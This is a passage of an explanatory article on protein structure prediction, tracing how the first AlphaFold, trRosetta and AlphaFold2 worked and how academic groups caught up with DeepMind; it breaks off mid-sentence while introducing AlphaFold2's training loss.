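# Academic replication of AlphaFold2 and whether the breakthrough needed DeepMind

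## Protein structure prediction, its tests and what counts as replication

AlphaFold2 is a computer program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, entered it in an international blind test in 2020, and its predictions came far closer to the laboratory measurements than those of any academic group. About seven months later, a university group had its own system, which came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy, and others have since retrained AlphaFold2's published design from scratch. All of these efforts are called replication, but they differ a good deal in what the academics had to work out for themselves. That difference determines how far each effort bears on whether the breakthrough needed DeepMind.

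### Sequence and structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and they write the protein's sequence as a string of letters, one for each residue (E for glutamate, K for lysine). Most chains fold into a compact shape, and the positions of the atoms in that shape are the structure, which largely determines what the protein can bind and do. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a review by assessors of the 2020 test, start from the premise that the sequence fully specifies the structure. If so, it should be possible to compute the structure from the sequence, which researchers had been trying to do for half a century.

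Protein sequences are easy to obtain, because anyone who has read an organism's DNA can translate its genes into protein sequences. Measuring a structure is harder. A laboratory has to produce enough of the protein, purify it, find conditions that suit the measurement and then collect good data. DeepMind's paper on human proteins, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, notes that a protein may prove unworkable at any of these stages. Lupas's group had X-ray data on one membrane receptor for almost a decade but could not determine its structure from them. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes AlphaFold2, says that one structure usually takes months to years of work. It reports around 100,000 distinct proteins with a measured structure, compared with billions of known sequences.

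The measured structures go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive founded in 1971. RCSB PDB (2026), the archive's American partner, counted 251,806 entries on April 1, 2026. About 203,000 of them came from X-ray crystallography, 33,000 from electron microscopy and 15,000 from nuclear magnetic resonance. Entries outnumber distinct proteins because laboratories often deposit several structures of the same protein. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on PDB structures released up to April 2018, which any university could have downloaded.

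A modern predictor takes in a protein's sequence, usually along with the sequences and known structures of related proteins, which it looks up in databases. It outputs coordinates for the protein's atoms. AlphaFold2 also estimates how accurate each residue's position is.

### How related sequences reveal a shape

The related sequences enter as a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table with one row per protein, often from many different organisms, and one column per position in the chain. The blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here*, written for non-specialists in July 2021, explains their use with a pair of electric charges. Glutamate carries a negative charge and lysine a positive one. Suppose that four organisms have the following amino acids at two distant positions of the same protein:

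| Organism | Position 12 | Position 87 |
|---|---|---|
| A | E (negative) | K (positive) |
| B | E (negative) | K (positive) |
| C | K (positive) | E (negative) |
| D | K (positive) | E (negative) |

Each position tolerates either amino acid, but comparing the two columns shows that the charges swap together, a pattern biologists call coevolution. If the positions varied independently, about half the sequences would pair E with E or K with K, but none do. Residues 12 and 87 probably touch in the folded protein, even though they are 75 places apart along the chain. Their opposite charges would attract and help to hold the shape. A mutation that flipped one charge would weaken the fold, and natural selection would then favour a second mutation that flipped the other. Four sequences are far too few to establish this, but real alignments often have thousands.

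A simple way to score it is mutual information, which compares how often a pair of amino acids occurs together with how often it would do so by chance:

MI(i,j) = Σ f_ij(a,b) · log₂ [ f_ij(a,b) / ( f_i(a) · f_j(b) ) ]

Here f_i(a) is the share of sequences with amino acid a at position i, and f_ij(a,b) is the share with a at position i and b at position j. The table above gives one bit, the maximum for two columns with two letters each.

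Mutual information works badly on real proteins, and Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, explained a main cause. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may vary together without ever touching. Their remedy was to fit all the pairs at once, with a model of how probable each whole sequence is:

P(A₁…A_L) = (1/Z) · exp[ Σ e_ij(A_i, A_j) + Σ h_i(A_i) ]

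The h terms capture how common each amino acid is at each position, the e terms capture direct couplings between positions, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The method picks the model with the most even probabilities among those that reproduce the observed pair frequencies. Couplings for A–B and B–C can account for the correlation between A and C, so the model doesn't need a strong A–C coupling. Marks and colleagues used the strongest couplings as distance constraints and folded fifteen proteins of 48 to 258 residues without a template. The error was 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms over at least two-thirds of each protein (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide).

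Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that from 2000 to 2014 only about 20% of the most confidently predicted long-range contacts were right. The figure rose to just under 50% in 2016 with better statistical methods, and to around 70% in 2018 with neural networks. All these methods need related sequences to compare, and even AlphaFold2 becomes markedly less accurate when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

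A template is the known structure of a related protein. Templates help because a protein's shape evolves much more slowly than its sequence. *AlphaFold 2 is here* shows four myoglobins, oxygen-storing proteins from different animals, that look almost identical although one of them shares only about a quarter of its amino acids with another. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that general-purpose coding agents, which were not built for this task, predict structures reasonably well with access to public sequence and structure databases and much worse without it.

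### Two blind tests

In the early 1990s several groups announced that they could predict protein structures, but some of their predictions were for proteins whose structures they already knew. In response, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. It has taken place every two years since. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Research groups typically have three weeks to send in models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors, who know the entrants only by number, then compare the models with the measured structures. The organisers sort the targets by difficulty, from those with an obvious template to "free modelling" targets, which have no detectable relative of known structure.

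For a long time the results were poor. Lupas and colleagues recall that the New York Times headlined its report on the second round "Proteins 1, Computer 0". By the 2024 round, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the entrants did not miss the fold of any single-protein target. The seventeenth round closed in Rome in November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Xinhua news agency report (毛 and 杨, 2026), lists a team from Nankai University and a national supercomputing centre in Tianjin as first for single proteins.

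CASP takes place every two years, but a group that finishes a system between rounds can test it in CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation), a weekly blind test that has run since 2012. The test is possible because the PDB publishes the sequences of forthcoming entries some days before their structures. According to *Beyond Single Chains* (Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025), CAMEO collects the new sequences each Saturday, sends a selection to the participating servers and stops accepting predictions on Wednesday, when the structures are released. All the servers work at the same time, so none has newer databases than another. However, CAMEO accepts only automated servers, which many CASP entrants do not run, so a high rank there means beating fewer competitors.

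### Three accuracy scores

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test. The scoring program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and looks at the alpha carbon (Cα) of each residue, an atom in the chain's backbone. It computes the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 Å of their true position, then the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å, and averages the four. A model with 40% of its alpha carbons within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 70. In practice the values mean roughly this:

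| GDT_TS | Quality of the model |
|---|---|
| 20 | Largely random |
| 50 | The chain takes broadly the right course through space, with many errors of detail |
| 70 | Both the overall course and the local stretches are accurate |
| 90 | Typical error about 1.5 Å; competitive with experiment |

A score of 100 is practically out of reach because the experimental measurements also contain errors. Researchers do not agree on a single threshold for experimental accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues set it at 90. Lupas and colleagues require 95 before they call a model as accurate as one built from experimental data, though they also place AlphaFold2's median of 92.4 in the experimental range.

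Random pairs of proteins get different GDT_TS values depending on their length, which makes a middling score hard to read. The TM-score corrects for this. For a protein of L residues it is

TM = (1/L) · Σ 1 / ( 1 + (d_i/d₀)² )

with d_i the distance between residue i in the model and in the measured structure, when the two overlap as well as possible. The scale d₀ grows with the length of the protein, and a residue that is off by exactly d₀ counts half. Xu and Zhang (2010), in *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?*, compared some 71 million random pairings and found typical values of about 0.17 or less. A score of 0.5 would come up by chance about once in 1.8 million tries, and pairs above it mostly have the same fold. Of the structures that Marks and colleagues ranked first for their fifteen proteins, seven score above 0.5 and the best reaches 0.7. Coevolution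 alone, in other words, often gave the fold in 2011 but nothing like atomic detail.

Both scores have trouble with proteins made of two or more parts on a flexible hinge. The overlay aligns the largest part, so the smaller one counts as wrong even if its internal shape is perfect. Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, avoided the overlay. The alpha-carbon version, lDDT-Cα, takes every pair of alpha carbons within 15 Å of each other in the measured structure and checks whether the distance between them in the model matches to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average of the four success rates, from 0 to 1. Even models with an entirely wrong fold had a median score of 0.20 on the version that uses all atoms.

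### Four achievements called replication

The least demanding kind of replication is to run released code. DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code in July 2021, together with its trained parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. *AlphaFold 2 is here* describes trying the code and reports that it worked on any protein. This check rules out a fluke or undisclosed human intervention in the predictions, but it is not evidence that anyone else could have produced the parameters.

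Retraining goes further, because a group takes the published design, starts from random parameters and trains the network itself. If the new network matches the original's accuracy, the published account was complete, and the group can report how much computing the training took in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). That figure helps show whether academics could have afforded the computing. However, it leaves out the failed experiments through which DeepMind found the design, because a group that retrains does not need to repeat them.

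Other groups have had to rebuild a system from a partial description, such as a conference talk. DeepMind's presentation in late 2020 gave less detail than CASP expects of its participants, so anyone who wanted a similar system before the paper came out had to invent the missing parts. Succeeding at this is evidence of skill outside DeepMind. However, these groups already knew that the problem could be solved and roughly which approach worked, which may have spared them years of doubt and failed attempts.

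Independent discovery would mean reaching AlphaFold2's accuracy without its code, its design or the news that it had worked. Nobody had done this by November 2020, when the news spread through the field. Only independent discovery bears directly on what would have happened if DeepMind had never worked on proteins, because other researchers would then have had no AlphaFold2 code, paper or talk to learn from.

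The weaker achievements still set a minimum for how long a team would have needed without hints. Hints rarely slow a group down, so if a team needed seven months with them, it would probably have needed longer without them. The maximum has to be estimated from how fast academic methods were improving before the announcement and how close their ideas already were to AlphaFold2's.

Distillation makes it harder to decide what counts as replication. It means training a model on another model's predictions, or on its own earlier predictions (self-distillation). DeepMind used self-distillation. A first version of AlphaFold2 predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the final version drew three-quarters of its training examples from that set and one-quarter from the PDB. An academic model trained on AlphaFold2's predictions depends on DeepMind's work even if its programmers wrote all the code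 themselves.

Researchers find out which parts of a system matter by ablation, which means removing one component and measuring how far accuracy falls. When Jumper and colleagues removed one large sequence database, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points of GDT_TS. Removing another lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Each database could largely compensate for the loss of the other, so either looked dispensable when tested alone. Ablation also tests only the finished system, so it doesn't measure the effort it took to find the design.

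These distinctions leave open which inputs the AlphaFold2 breakthrough depended on (computing power, engineering, the particular people or data) and how soon others would have made it. Specialists disagree on how surprising it was. Lupas and colleagues, who watched the entries come in, wrote that no one was prepared for it, while Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023), in *3 = 1 + 2*, argue that earlier advances in predicting backbone angles and distance maps had foreshadowed it.

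## trRosetta and the academic response to the first AlphaFold

Academic groups had to catch up with DeepMind twice, first after CASP13 in 2018, when the original AlphaFold won the category for proteins without a template. Within a year, six researchers at universities in China and the United States had built trRosetta, which scored higher than AlphaFold on the same proteins. They had heard DeepMind explain its method, which was a fairly short step from what academics were already doing.

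### Neural networks before DeepMind

In the early 2010s, predicting a protein's structure without a template came to involve two stages. Statistical methods turned the alignment into a list of probable contacts, usually defined as pairs of residues whose beta carbons (the first atoms of their side chains) lie within 8 Å of each other. A folding program then searched for a shape that satisfied as many contacts as possible. The leading programs were Rosetta, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, and I-TASSER, from Yang Zhang's group.

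Neural networks already helped with the first stage, but they were shallow. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, mention two earlier contact predictors with two layers and one with five. Their network, from Jinbo Xu's group, was far deeper and used a residual design, which had just done very well in image recognition contests. Each block of a residual network computes a correction and adds it to its input, which makes it practical to train networks with many layers.

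Xu's group could borrow this design because a contact map is structured like an image. For a protein of L residues, the map is an L by L grid in which the cell in row i and column j records whether residues i and j touch. Predicting contacts is much like labelling the pixels of an image. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who has built structure predictors himself, describes the Xu group's paper as the closest the field came to an "ImageNet moment", a reference to the 2012 contest in which deep learning first beat conventional image recognition.

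Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that groups were already testing the new networks at CASP12 in 2016, but the clear gain came at CASP13, where several groups reached similar contact precision. The top three groups there (DeepMind, Zhang's and Xu's) all used deep residual networks with coevolution data as input.

Xu had also begun to predict distances instead of yes-or-no contacts. He posted a preprint on this a few weeks before the CASP13 results came out, and some researchers expected him to win, according to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). AlQuraishi thought Xu and DeepMind had arrived at distance prediction independently.

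### How the first AlphaFold worked

The first AlphaFold kept the two stages but passed much more information from one to the other. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of 220 residual blocks trained on 29,427 domains from the PDB (a domain is a part of a protein that folds on its own). For every pair of residues, the network outputs a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 Å. A narrow distribution indicates a confident prediction, and these predictions were more accurate.

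Xu's method kept only the most likely distance for each pair. AlphaFold used the whole distribution to build an energy function for the protein in question:

V_distance = − Σ [ log P(d_ij | sequence, MSA) − log P(d_ij | length) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of residues, and d_ij is the distance between residues i and j in a candidate structure. The energy is low when the network assigns high probability to these distances. The second term corrects for how common each distance is in proteins of that length, which DeepMind estimated with a smaller network that was given neither the sequence nor the alignment. Two further energy terms favour plausible backbone angles and keep atoms from overlapping.

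Two angles per residue determine the shape of the backbone. A program can therefore use gradient descent, calculating how a small change in each angle would affect the energy and then adjusting all the angles at once to lower it. At CASP13, DeepMind repeated this procedure 5,000 times for each chain, from different starting points, and looked for the structures with the lowest energy.

Older programs had assembled structures from short fragments by trial and error. DeepMind started the same way and discovered only midway through CASP13 that gradient descent worked, according to its conference slides (Evans, Jumper and colleagues, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*).

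In an ablation on DeepMind's own test proteins, removing the distance term cut the full system's average TM-score from about 0.64 to 0.27. Merging the 64 distance ranges into fewer than six also hurt accuracy. Removing the correction for common distances made little difference, although AlQuraishi had left the conference thinking it mattered a lot.

### How far ahead it was

CASP13 had 43 domains with no template or only a doubtful one. AlphaFold reached a TM-score of 0.7 or more on 24 of them, and the next best group did so on 14. On the 31 domains that clearly had no template, AlphaFold's summed z-score was 52.8 and the runner-up's was 36.6. A z-score measures how many standard deviations an entry lies above the average.

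AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold's lead with the usual progress between CASP rounds, taking the average gain in GDT_TS from 2012 to 2016 as one unit. Zhang's second-placed group had improved on the previous round's best by almost exactly one unit, and AlphaFold by about 1.8. The first unit reflected the whole field's move to deep learning, so DeepMind's own addition was a little less than two years of recent progress. AlQuraishi pointed out that the academic gain from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large as DeepMind's and had made few if any headlines. The calculation is rough because it rests on three rounds whose targets may have differed in difficulty. In 2020 AlQuraishi still placed the first AlphaFold within the usual expectations of academic progress, "albeit at an accelerated rate".

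The contact predictions also suggest that DeepMind's network was not far ahead. DeepMind's slides on the network (Evans, Jumper and colleagues, *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*) give a precision of 44.7% for long-range contacts on the 31 domains, counting as many top predictions for each domain as it has residues. The developers of trRosetta later calculated the same figure for Xu's method. Groups count domain lengths in slightly different ways, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, AlphaFold's lead on these proteins probably came more from predicting full distance distributions and using them to fold the proteins than from finding contacts.

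AlQuraishi thought that academics already had most of AlphaFold's components. Xu's group had distance predictions but a simple folding program, while Zhang's had a sophisticated folding program but only contact predictions. Each group kept its methods secret until the CASP results came out, so nobody combined the two. He guessed that a combination might have rivalled AlphaFold, but that without DeepMind the field might not have produced one until CASP14. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to its simple ideas and half to careful engineering of the network. If that was right, he wrote, academic groups should improve substantially "in fairly short order".

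### How trRosetta works

trRosetta stands for transform-restrained Rosetta. In *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations*, Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues (2020) kept AlphaFold's general scheme, but predicted angles as well as distances and used Baker's Rosetta to fold the protein.

The program first builds five alignments for each protein, using stricter or looser criteria for which sequences count as related. It runs the network on each alignment and keeps the one that gives the most confident predictions. The fifth alignment can draw on a collection of about 7 billion sequences, many of them from metagenomics, the sequencing of DNA from environmental samples without first isolating the organisms.

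From the alignment, the program computes 526 numbers for every pair of positions. Eighty-four of them describe the two positions separately: which amino acid the target protein has there, how common each amino acid is in that column and how much the column varies. The rest measure coevolution, starting from the covariance

C_ij(a,b) = f_ij(a,b) − f_i(a) · f_j(b)

This value is positive when amino acids a and b occur together at positions i and j more often than chance would produce. The program collects these values for all pairs in one matrix, adds a constant to the diagonal to keep the calculation stable, and inverts the matrix. The inversion separates direct couplings from indirect ones, as the probability model of Marks and colleagues does. With 21 symbols (twenty amino acids and a gap), there are 21 × 21 = 441 couplings for each pair of positions, and one additional number summarises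 their strength.

Inverting the matrix is slightly less accurate than fitting a full probability model but much faster. The group could therefore recompute the couplings during training, using a different random selection of sequences from the alignment each time. This variation in the input helps to stop the network from memorising its training proteins.

The 526 numbers go into a network of 61 residual blocks. Each filter combines nine cells of the L by L grid at a time, and successive blocks space these cells further apart so information can travel across the grid. The network predicts the distance between each pair of residues, using 36 ranges of 0.5 Å up to 20 Å and one more for anything beyond. It also predicts their relative orientation. One angle describes the rotation around the line between their beta carbons, and two angles for each residue give the direction of the other.

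Together with the distances, the angles fully determine the relative position of two residues. The review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* points out that distances alone cannot distinguish a structure from its mirror image, because both have the same distances. According to the review, an earlier academic system, NEMO, had already predicted orientations, and trRosetta made the idea popular.

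The next step turns the predictions into restraints, energy terms that pull the model towards the predicted geometry. For distances the formula is

score(i) = −ln p_i + ln [ (d_i / d_N)^1.57 · p_N ]

where p_i is the probability of range i, d_i is its distance, and N is the last range, just under 20 Å. Suppose that the last range has a probability of 1%. A range around 6 Å with a probability of 30% then scores about −5.3, and a range around 12 Å with a probability of 0.1% scores about +1.5. Lower is better, so the restraint pulls the two residues towards 6 Å. The angles get a similar score without the distance factor.

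Rosetta then builds 150 rough models, in which a single point stands for each side chain. It varies the starting shape, the minimum probability for including a restraint, and the order in which it applies the restraints. It refines the 50 best models in full atomic detail and returns the one with the lowest energy. The models depend almost entirely on the restraints. Yang and colleagues found that the models hardly changed without Rosetta's own coarse energy terms but were very poor without the restraints.

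### Cost and results

The training set consisted of 15,051 protein chains from the PDB, all released before CASP13 began on 1 May 2018. The group trained five networks and averaged their predictions. Each network took about nine days on a single Nvidia Titan RTX, a desktop graphics card, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours for all five. DeepMind averaged four distance networks, each trained for about five days on eight GPU workers. That comes to about 3,800 GPU-hours if each worker was one GPU.

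| | First AlphaFold | trRosetta |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 29,427 domains | 15,051 chains |
| Residual blocks | 220 | 61 |
| Networks averaged | 4 | 5 |
| GPU-hours for these networks | about 3,800 | about 1,100 |
| Mean TM-score, 31 CASP13 domains | 0.587 | 0.625 |

The two GPU-hour figures are not strictly comparable, because the processors may have differed in speed. Both also exclude failed experiments, and DeepMind's excludes several smaller networks. But a university laboratory could have supplied either amount of computing. A desktop with one such GPU could have trained all five trRosetta networks in about six weeks.

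On the 31 domains without a template, trRosetta's average TM-score was 6.5% higher than AlphaFold's and 27% higher than that of Zhang's server, which averaged 0.491. Results varied a lot between proteins. On one target, trRosetta scored 0.72 and AlphaFold 0.43. On another, trRosetta scored 0.38 and AlphaFold 0.67, mainly because most of the related sequences covered only the other half of the protein.

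Yang and colleagues acknowledge two advantages trRosetta had in the comparison. AlphaFold's predictions were blind, whereas the trRosetta group ran its test after the CASP13 results were out. The trRosetta group also had newer sequence databases. These can make a difference, since according to Evans and colleagues, updating AlphaFold's data from before CASP12 to the latest available had raised its contact precision by roughly 4%.

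A stripped-down version of trRosetta helps separate the effect of newer data from that of the network's design. It predicted only distances, had 36 blocks, and left out the random selection of sequences and the choice among alignments. Its contact precision was 44.3%, about the same as Xu's at CASP13, and its TM-score was 0.537, below AlphaFold's. Using the full network's distances raised the TM-score to 0.592, and adding the angles raised it to 0.625. Newer data alone therefore did not put trRosetta ahead. Its lead of 0.038 over AlphaFold, measured on 31 domains after CASP13, is too small to establish that trRosetta was the better system, but it is good evidence that the group had caught up.

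Yang and colleagues also tested trRosetta on 131 CAMEO targets that were newer than all its training data. Its average score was 0.621, about 9% above that of Robetta, the best competing server. AlphaFold was not among the servers tested, so the result confirms trRosetta's accuracy on new proteins but does not show how it compares with AlphaFold.

### What the group took from DeepMind

Yang and colleagues' preprint is dated 18 November 2019, about eleven and a half months after the CASP13 conference in early December 2018. Their network was probably ready sooner, since the file of trained parameters in the public *trRosetta* code repository is named "model2019_07". DeepMind's full paper did not appear until 15 January 2020, so the group can't have worked from it.

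The trRosetta team had a good deal of information about AlphaFold from CASP13, where DeepMind had submitted a short abstract (Evans, Jumper and colleagues, *De novo structure prediction with deep-learning based scoring*) and given two talks. The slides on the network list its 220 blocks and 21 million parameters, the input features, the training set and the number of models averaged. The slides on folding show how to turn the predicted distances into an energy and minimise it. DeepMind also said in the slides that it would publish its methods in a paper but had no current plans to release the code or set up a public server. AlQuraishi recalls that the talks gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results right away, and that the team freely answered questions at a poster session. Baker and Sergey Ovchinnikov, who both worked on trRosetta, are among the people he thanks for discussions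 at the conference.

Yang and colleagues credit both Xu and AlphaFold for the idea of predicting a probability for each distance, and AlphaFold for generating structures by minimising an energy built from those probabilities. They cite the conference abstract for AlphaFold's method. Their own additions were the angles, the fast calculation of couplings inside the network and the folding procedure in Rosetta. In a later article, trRosetta's developers (Du and colleagues, 2021) also describe the successes at CASP13 as their inspiration.

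DeepMind had borrowed from academics as well. AlphaFold used Rosetta's energy terms to keep atoms apart and Rosetta's relaxation procedure to finish its models. Senior and colleagues also cite a 1997 paper from Baker's group for their correction for common distances. David Jones of University College London, who had built contact predictors for years, advised the team and co-authored the paper. All the structures and sequences AlphaFold used came from public databases.

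Baker's laboratory had much more expertise in proteins than in neural networks. Yang and colleagues mention their "relative lack of expertise with deep learning" and say that free software such as Google's TensorFlow had made the technique accessible to non-experts. They thought the harder part was now choosing the right problem, data and input features. This may understate their own contribution, since few groups had a mature folding program to attach to a new network. They also started from a design that DeepMind had shown to work, so they avoided repeating its long detour through fragment assembly.

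Other academics were moving toward similar methods. In *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) concluded from their CASP13 entry that the field should predict finer distance intervals and fold with methods such as gradient descent. They could have seen DeepMind's results by then, so their plan isn't independent evidence. Xu's preprint came out before those results and so does count as independent evidence. Given that preprint, academics would likely have reached the first AlphaFold's accuracy without DeepMind, though probably later.

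A small university group could therefore match a frontier laboratory's system within a year, and perhaps surpass it, when the laboratory had disclosed its method and was less than one CASP round ahead. The group needed little computing power, but it relied on Rosetta and decades of work with proteins. DeepMind soon regained its lead with AlphaFold2, for which it replaced almost all of the first system's components, according to Du and colleagues. At CASP14, Baker's group finished a distant second with an improved trRosetta.

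## AlphaFold2 and what DeepMind put into it

AlphaFold2 competed at CASP14 between May and July 2020, in a field that had improved a good deal since 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the automatic servers of 2020, some of them public, did about as well as the best entries of any kind in 2018. AlphaFold2 outperformed several academic groups that had themselves overtaken the first AlphaFold.

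### The lead at CASP14

AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 across the hardest. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) compares this with a best of under 60 in 2018 and around 40 in 2016. Baker's group took second and third place with entries based on trRosetta. The z-scores below come from the official ranking by the Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs CASP, and the errors come from Jumper and colleagues.

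| | AlphaFold2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score, 92 domains | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| Average z-score | 2.65 | 0.99 |
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

The errors are root-mean-square distances between predicted and measured atom positions, excluding the worst-placed 5% of residues. In summed z-score, Baker's two entries were less than two points apart, and AlphaFold2 was more than 150 points ahead of both.

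*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* reports that AlphaFold2 had the best model for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best for about a third. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group scored higher. The two counts may treat ties or multiple submissions differently, but in both AlphaFold2 was best on almost every target. Its lead was largest on the hardest targets, where Lupas and colleagues report that AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80 and the second-best model below 60. At those scores, the second-best model has the overall shape right, and AlphaFold2 also has most of the details right.

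Some of the assessors were suspicious at first. They knew the entrant only as group 427, and in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that it had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's group then offered its membrane receptor as a target, because nobody could have copied a structure that was still unsolved. AlphaFold2's model scored around 80 and the next best around 55. Lupas's group readily solved the structure starting from AlphaFold2's model, but the other models had too many local errors to be used this way. The best server prediction for this target came from the Chinese company Tencent, and eleven other groups had submitted it as their own best answer.

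Human judgement contributed little to the result. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that a single researcher, rotating weekly, ran the system and checked each prediction. The team intervened substantially on three targets, which raised the average GDT_TS over all domains by 1.14 points. For one of these targets, an enzyme of 2,180 residues, the original network produced partly collapsed structures. The team first worked around this by predicting the domains separately and feeding them back in as templates, then found that further training on longer stretches of protein fixed the problem. With the improved network, the manual interventions added only 0.01 points to the average.

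Five of the 92 domains scored below 70. One was a protein that takes its shape as part of an assembly of dozens of copies, which the entrants could not have known. For another low-scoring target, the error seems to have been in the experiment. When specialists reanalysed the magnetic resonance data, the revised structure matched AlphaFold2's model with a GDT_TS of 89.

### From the alignment to a table of residue pairs

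AlphaFold2 finds related sequences and templates with standard academic search programs and four sequence collections. One of these, the Big Fantastic Database, was specially made for DeepMind. It groups 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families, and because DeepMind released it publicly, several other CASP14 teams used it too.

The first difference is that AlphaFold2 takes in the sequence alignment itself, while trRosetta's network receives only summary statistics of it and never processes the individual sequences. According to *Inside AlphaFold2*, a technical blog post from 2025, AlphaFold2 fully processes about 512 representative sequences and uses less computation on around 5,000 more.

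The main part of the network, the Evoformer, maintains two tables. One has a row for each sequence in the alignment and a column for each residue. The other has a cell for every pair of residues and comes to hold information about their relative position. Each cell contains a list of numbers, 256 in the first table and 128 in the second. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks has its own parameters and updates both tables.

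Most of these updates use attention, the operation at the core of large language models. For each item, the network computes a weight for every other item and then takes a weighted average of their contents. Attention connects any two items in one step, whereas a residual network needs many layers to connect distant cells. Within a row of the alignment table, the weight that residue i gives to residue j is

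weight(i,j) = softmax_j ( q_i · k_j / √c + b_ij )

Here q_i and k_j are lists of c numbers that the network computes from the two cells, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The term b_ij comes from the pair table, so if that table indicates that i and j are close, the network gives their relationship more weight when it processes the sequences. A second round of attention works down each column, comparing the sequences at that position.

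Information also flows the other way, from the alignment to the pairs:

pair(i,j) ← pair(i,j) + Linear [ (1/N) · Σ_s u_si ⊗ v_sj ]

The sum runs over the N sequences. The terms u_si and v_sj are short lists of numbers computed from the cells of sequence s at positions i and j, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. "Linear" stands for a weighted sum with learned weights. If u and v only marked which amino acid occupies each cell, the average would be the table of pair frequencies f_ij that the older coevolution methods start from. AlphaFold2 can learn to mark something more useful, and it recomputes the average in every block from the updated alignment table.

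*AlphaFold 2 is here* gives an example of why the exchange helps. Suppose the alignment shows a correlation between residues A and B. The network records in the pair table that they are probably close. If they are, their neighbors in the chain, C and D, may be close too. The network can then check the alignment for a correlation between C and D that was too weak to notice before. Earlier methods went from sequences to geometry once and could not use the inferred geometry to reexamine the sequences.

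The pair table has a problem of its own, which is that its cells have to be consistent with one another. If residue i is 5 Å from residue k, and k is 6 Å from j, then i and j cannot be more than 11 Å apart. A network that predicts each distance separately can easily produce a set that no three-dimensional object satisfies. The Evoformer therefore updates the cell for i and j using the two other sides of every triangle they belong to:

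pair(i,j) ← pair(i,j) + g_ij · Linear [ Σ_k u_ik · v_jk ]

The sum runs over all third residues k. The lists u and v now come from the pair table, and the factor g_ij, between 0 and 1, scales the update. A second operation, triangle attention, updates the cell for i and j using the cells for i and k, with weights that depend on the cell for j and k.

Both operations make it easy for the network to learn the triangle inequality, but neither forces the distances to obey it. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi considers this a general lesson, since many researchers, including his own group, had been trying to impose such constraints mathematically.

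### From residue pairs to atoms

The first AlphaFold and trRosetta used a separate procedure to fold the protein, whereas AlphaFold2's network outputs the coordinates itself. This allows end-to-end training, in which an error in the final position of an atom leads to adjustments in every layer, including those that process the alignment. Training the earlier systems improved the predicted distances, but that did not guarantee better structures.

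The structure module produces the coordinates. It represents each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves them apart in eight rounds that share one set of parameters. Nothing holds neighbouring residues together during this process, so the module can correct one region without disturbing another. In the first AlphaFold, changing one backbone angle swung the rest of the chain around. A penalty late in training pushes the module to join the chain properly. After prediction, a conventional physics program removes the remaining flaws, though this does not improve the accuracy scores.

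In each round, the module applies a form of attention that takes account of the current positions. DeepMind calls it invariant point attention. Leaving out some constants, the weights are

weight(i,j) = softmax_j ( q_i · k_j / √c + b_ij − γ · Σ_p | x_ip − y_jp |² )

The first two terms are the same as before. For the third, the module generates several points around residue i and several around residue j, each defined relative to its residue's own position and orientation, and measures how far apart the two sets are. The farther apart they are, the more the weight is reduced. The network can learn where to place the points, so it could, for example, place them where a partner residue should be. The module is called "invariant" because if the whole protein rotates or shifts, all the points move with it and the distances between them stay the same. The network therefore doesn't have to learn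 separately what a protein looks like from every direction.

After each round, the module updates the positions and orientations. Small additional networks predict the accuracy of each residue and the side-chain angles, which determine the positions of the remaining atoms.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a structure is. DeepMind devised one called the frame-aligned point error:

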